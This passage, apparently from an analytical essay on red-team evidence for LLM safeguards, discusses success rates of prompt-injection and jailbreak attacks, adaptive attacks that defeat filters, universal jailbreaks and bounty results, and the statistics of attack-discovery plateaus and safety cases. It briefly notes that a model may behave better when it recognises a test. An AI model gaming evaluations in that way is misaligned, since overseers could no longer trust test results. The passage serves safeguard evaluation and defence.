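| Attack success, unseen InjecAgent family | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attack success, average of all unseen families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% |

Training made one attack family five points more successful, but the average success rate across unseen families fell by 13.7 points. The rise also comes from a single experiment, so it is weak evidence that narrow training generally makes unseen attacks more successful.

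The lower average doesn't clearly show generalisation either. The paper lists five held-out families, and two of them share names with the two templates that the generated training attacks had clustered around. The attacking model had apparently rediscovered part of the test set. Since the average fell by 13.7 points while the success rate on InjecAgent rose by five, the rates for the other four families must have fallen by a total of about 73 points. The two rediscovered families could account for most or all of that.

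He and colleagues also rewarded the attacking model for finding attack strategies unlike its earlier ones. Over five rounds, the success rate of another held-out attack family fell from 50% to 20% with this reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. These trends suggest that rewarding variety helped, but the two runs ended only five points apart.

A comparison of training sets in their final method is more convincing. A defence trained only on fixed attacks let through 26.0% of held-out fixed attacks and 50.0% of adaptive ones. Training on the varied, generated attacks instead lowered those rates to 4.2% and 17.5%.

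Good results on fixed attacks may be poor evidence of how a defense will perform against an attacker who adapts. In the same study, PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections, cut the average success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 3.3%. Against six adaptive attacks, the filter did not lower the average success rate, which was 33.8% with it and 32.1% without it. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, chosen because they were already vulnerable, so the fixed and adaptive rates are not directly comparable.

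### A plateau claim that could fail

A red team can make its plateau claim testable by writing down, before anyone searches for new attacks, what result would prove it wrong. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. **State the claim.** For example: "Of the working attacks that outsiders find on this version of the model in the next three months, at most 5% will belong to classes missing from our set." The claim should also specify the outsiders' access and effort.
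2. **Freeze everything.** This includes the attack set, the sorting rule, the defence and its thresholds. It also includes the judge that decides whether an attack worked, because, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains, one judge can count a response as a success and another can reject the same response.
3. **Find independent attackers.** They should not see the attack set, and at least some should use methods the team has not tried. They keep every success, including repeats, with its date and the effort spent.
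4. **Check for leaks.** Someone outside the team looks for attacks, close variants, sources and generators that the held-out attacks share with the frozen set or the defence's training data.
5. **Sort the attacks blind.** Sorters receive old and new attacks mixed together, without knowing who found them, and can answer "none of these". At least two people decide separately whether an attack needs a new class.
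6. **Report both measurements.** The team gives the miss rate and the failure rate for each source and class, along with the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.
7. **Let attackers adapt.** After the fixed attacks, the outsiders attack the frozen defence directly and revise whatever fails. The team reports these results separately.

*AutoPI* shows how blind sorting can work on a large scale. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful attack from its text alone, without identifying the attacker, and a label normally counted if at least two calls agreed. But the provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, and 119 of the 2,485 texts had too few labels to use. If the filter tends to block the most harmful or unusual attacks, a coverage test could lose the most important ones. The team should send those texts to human sorters or count them as misses.

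It also has to decide in advance how many attacks to collect. The table shows how many it would need to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, and how often a good set, with a true miss rate of 1%, would pass.

| Misses allowed | Attacks needed | Chance that a good set passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest held-out attacks, but a good set would fail it almost half the time. These numbers also assume that the attacks are independent. A hundred attacks from three people who share ideas would not be enough, so the team might count only one randomly chosen successful attack per person. A competition with several hundred participants could supply enough attacks under that rule.

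If the claim fails, the team should add the missing classes to its set and test again with new held-out attacks, because it has now used the old ones to build the set.

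## From a plateau to a claim about safety

A flat discovery curve may be most of the evidence a developer has when deciding on a release. People can read such a curve in three ways, and much of their disagreement is about how often a search levels off despite having missed a lot.

### Three readings of a plateau

On the optimistic reading, a plateau means the team has found most of the classes. Attackers borrow from one another, so millions of different attacks may come from a limited stock of techniques. If new testers with new tools keep finding the same techniques, they have probably seen most of the stock.

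Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. The experts' attacks included far more universal jailbreaks (385 against 63 on Grok 4.5, and 231 against 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro), but the two sets tended to succeed on the same models and subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten pairs of model and subject. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new kinds of weakness.

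However, both sets used the same 67 techniques, so neither could have revealed a technique outside the list. The correlation also compares where the attacks succeeded, not how they worked. Timm and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and they left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

A plateau can be read more modestly as a short-range forecast that helps a team decide when to stop a search. The team with 200 attacks expects about 2.5 new classes from its next 100 successes. If those successes would cost $20,000, each new class would cost about $8,000, and the team might learn more by spending the money on a different kind of search. The team can check this forecast and doesn't need to assume anything about the rest of the attack space. But the forecast applies only to the current search, so other searches may still be worth running.

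On the sceptical reading, the curve flattens because people run out of ideas and automated attackers start repeating similar attacks, which can happen whether or not the attack set covers the space. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the defences, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test only risks their designers had defined in advance, while only two look for entirely unforeseen risks. If a model stops producing surprises on the other 208, that is weak evidence that none remain.

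### How far a plateau should change our minds

Suppose we say that an attack set "covers" the space if its classes account for at least 95% of the working attacks that outsiders will find in the next three months. Before the search, we think there is a 50% chance that the set meets this standard. We also think the search will reach a plateau with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. After seeing a plateau, the probability that the set covers the space is

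0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The plateau has raised our confidence that the attack set is good by only ten percentage points, from 50% to 60%. Among 100 teams in this position, 50 would have good sets and 50 would have poor ones. About 45 of the good sets and 30 of the poor ones would produce a plateau, so 30 of the 75 plateaus would be misleading.

The result depends heavily on how likely a plateau is when coverage is poor:

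| Chance of a plateau if coverage is poor | Chance of good coverage after a plateau |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 90% |

A sceptical reader would choose a number near the top of the first column, and an optimistic reader would choose one near the bottom. Several results support a high number. One of the searches in *AutoPI* levelled off after finding 20 of 34 techniques, and a short, fixed list of classes will produce a plateau almost regardless of what attackers do.

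A developer could also estimate the probability that a search reaches a plateau while missing attack classes that work. It would choose models vulnerable to known attack classes that are missing from the set, have new teams search them in the usual way, and apply the same rule for declaring a plateau. If 12 of 20 searches reached a plateau without finding the missing classes, the estimate would be 0.6. The true probability may be higher, because known classes are probably easier to find than undiscovered ones.

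With the original numbers, a curve that keeps rising is stronger evidence about coverage than one that flattens. The chance that the curve keeps rising is 0.1 if coverage is good and 0.4 if it is poor, so a rising curve would lower our confidence in good coverage from 50% to 20%.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If we had started at 10%, the plateau would have raised our confidence only to 14%. Even 10% seems too high for the claim that the set covers every attack that could work.

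### How much a test without failures can show

Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests that find nothing harmful. Let q1 be the chance that one trial elicits harm if the model's risk is elevated, and q0 the chance if the risk is acceptable. If n independent trials all find nothing, the odds that the risk is elevated are multiplied by

((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

In the earlier example of 520 clean prompts, where q1 is one in 1,000 and q0 is one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. This lowers a 50% prior probability of elevated risk to about 44%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Relabelling or reformatting the results afterwards cannot raise this ceiling.

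The ratio required depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is 100 times worse and we start from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 1/100 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the benchmark has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 if both rates are 100 times lower. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about one in 72,000.

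In the plateau example, the equivalent ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A developer would need 12 independent plateaus to bring the combined ratio down to 1/100, and plateaus from teams that share methods would not be independent.

Red teams that adapt can do much better than a benchmark, but only if they tend to succeed against risky models and fail against acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates:

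| Test | Independent trials | q1 | q0 | Ratio if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates risky from acceptable models | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Campaign that breaks nearly every model | 1 campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| The same, repeated | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |

The two kinds of campaign succeed equally often against risky models, but one failure of the first kind is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second. We therefore can't judge how reassuring a failure is from the attack success rate alone.

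An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a new operator or random seed, starting with no information from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

A developer can estimate q1 by running the same campaign against a reference model known to have the weakness. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this rate. The other rate, q0, is harder to estimate because it requires a model that the developer has good reason to consider acceptable. The reference results will also overstate the campaign's chance of exposing the real target's weaknesses if that target behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

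The table shows how many prompts must be run without a harmful response to keep the chance of missing a given harm rate below 5%. Kaur also compared these numbers with the sizes of eight widely used test suites.

| True harm rate | Prompts needed | Suites large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 of 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | None |

This audit checks only size and assumes harm rates, so "7 of 8" does not show that seven suites work. The largest, SafetyBench, has 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and the smallest, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much. Many suites reuse templates, which makes their prompts less informative than independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

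Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed harm. At a rate of 1%, with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful responses. The comparison therefore gives a developer no reason to dismiss a serious failure on an otherwise clean benchmark. Kaur also points out that one reproducible harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, while a clean benchmark is almost no evidence that it can't.

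### One severe attack among many mild ones

A minor jailbreak counts the same as a universal one in both harm rates and class counts. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks based on its four severity criteria, with levels from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

If each severity level is five times as serious as the one below it, one jailbreak at level 4 is as serious as 125 at level 1. A red team that finds 100 level-1 classes and misses one level-4 class has then found 99% of the classes but only 44% of the total severity. Most benchmarks could not reveal this gap because they don't distinguish levels of severity. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 do, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

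Severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Other jailbreaks become more serious with time. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once it is public. A team that rates a possible undiscovered class as mild because it would be hard to find should also score it as if it were already public.

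A successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. In tests of its earlier classifiers, Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects attackers can probably develop new ones that preserve more of the model's ability. A plateau in newly discovered attack classes would not rule this out, because a better version of a known attack does not count as a new class.

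### How developers word their results

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of claim. A descriptive claim reports what happened in a test, an inferential claim generalises beyond the test, and an evaluative claim makes a judgement, such as that one system is safer than another. They argue that red teams often move from descriptive claims to the other two kinds without enough evidence.

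Anthropic reports "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" for its production classifiers. This claim is descriptive, and "yet" rightly allows that one may be found later. A reader could still take it as the inferential claim that universal jailbreaks are absent or extremely rare.

Bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on all eight questions, in 695,000 queries against the last-generation system. If the production system were no better, we would expect 1.1 in the 198,000 queries against it, and there would still be a 32% chance that Anthropic could report finding none. If we had given even odds to "as weak as before" and "no universal jailbreaks", finding none would raise the probability of the second to 76%. This estimate is rough because it treats queries as independent and ignores the changes in the bounty's rules.

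Anthropic is similarly careful about Fable 5, saying in its June statement that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak "at the time of writing" and that experts were still looking. But it also predicts that "the vast majority of jailbreaks will not successfully unblock dangerous behaviors". This prediction covers attacks nobody has found yet, so a record of past jailbreaks is not enough to support it. It could also be true even if the small minority that succeed included a universal jailbreak.

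Timm and colleagues handle their null results well. They report finding no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but say this does not guarantee security. They also estimate the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak with their method, if one exists, and note that the true cost could be unlimited.

Their caution is justified. If the 1,000 random attacks were an even sample of the 100 million possible combinations, finding no universal jailbreak would mean that at most about 0.3% of the combinations are universal jailbreaks, which could still be 300,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, which concerned a sample of fixed attacks.

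Some organisations make no claims about how effective safeguards are. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, does not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to novel attacks.

### What red-team evidence has to show in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. There is no agreed test for that evidence yet, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends assessing each major deployment separately, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

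In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, describe the safeguards, and document evidence that they work. Outsiders should gather or assess some of that evidence. Developers should also plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make old evidence obsolete. They should then explain why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. Under this guidance, a plateau before release could be one piece of evidence, but developers would still need to test again later.

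*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which novices with less than $30,000 want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The red team measures how long it takes to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, rather than counting attack classes.

The developer then estimates risk by combining these times with estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. Suppose a novice would need 40 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. The novice then needs 100 days, and many will give up sooner. A universal jailbreak could cut the extra 60 days to almost nothing for anyone who has a copy.

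For this argument to work, the red team must be at least as well equipped as the novices, more skilled on average, and strongly rewarded for success. Clymer and colleagues also say that the developer should not train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the same patching process it uses after release. Otherwise the safeguards could overfit to one team's methods, and the test would overestimate the delay.

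Their case does not require the red team to have found every attack class. It includes a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, and the developer has committed to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month of noticing it. This is a more realistic basis for a release than claiming that no such jailbreak exists.

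But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, and the developer's one month starts only when it notices the danger, so the developer has two months to notice. If criminals kept the jailbreak secret for longer, the risk could cross the limit before the developer had finished responding. Clymer and colleagues propose continuous red teaming, bounties and even buying jailbreaks on black markets. These would all help, but none guarantees that the developer will learn of a private attack in time.

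They acknowledge that their model is simple and its inputs are highly uncertain. The model also suits slow threats better than fast ones. If an attacker can do serious damage with a few requests in a few days, a one-month response is too slow, and the developer needs stronger evidence before release. The Google DeepMind paper similarly says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but more research is needed to relate this to overall risk.

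### The further evidence each claim needs

**The next-period claim** needs the least support. The team should state how much further red-teaming effort the forecast covers, keep its methods and target the same, and show that an earlier forecast of the same kind was accurate.

The missing-mass claim also requires nearly independent attacks, and both an estimate of the missing mass and an upper limit on it. To apply these figures to criminals, the team would need evidence that criminals choose attacks in roughly the same way as its testers, and such evidence is scarce.

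To support the remaining-classes claim, a developer needs separate searches with different methods and little shared knowledge, and people who sort the attacks into classes without knowing who found them. The developer also has to assume something about how rare a class can be. It would usually be better to make a claim that a held-out test can refute, such as the earlier claim that at most 5% of attacks come from missing classes.

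**The severity claim** needs different evidence. The developer should rate the severity of every successful attack, including how capable the jailbroken model remains and whether weaker models could do the same harm. It should also run several independent campaigns that look specifically for universal jailbreaks, and report how often such campaigns find a universal jailbreak in a model known to have one. Since these campaigns may still miss some severe attacks, the developer also needs evidence that it would notice a new one and respond before attackers could do serious harm.
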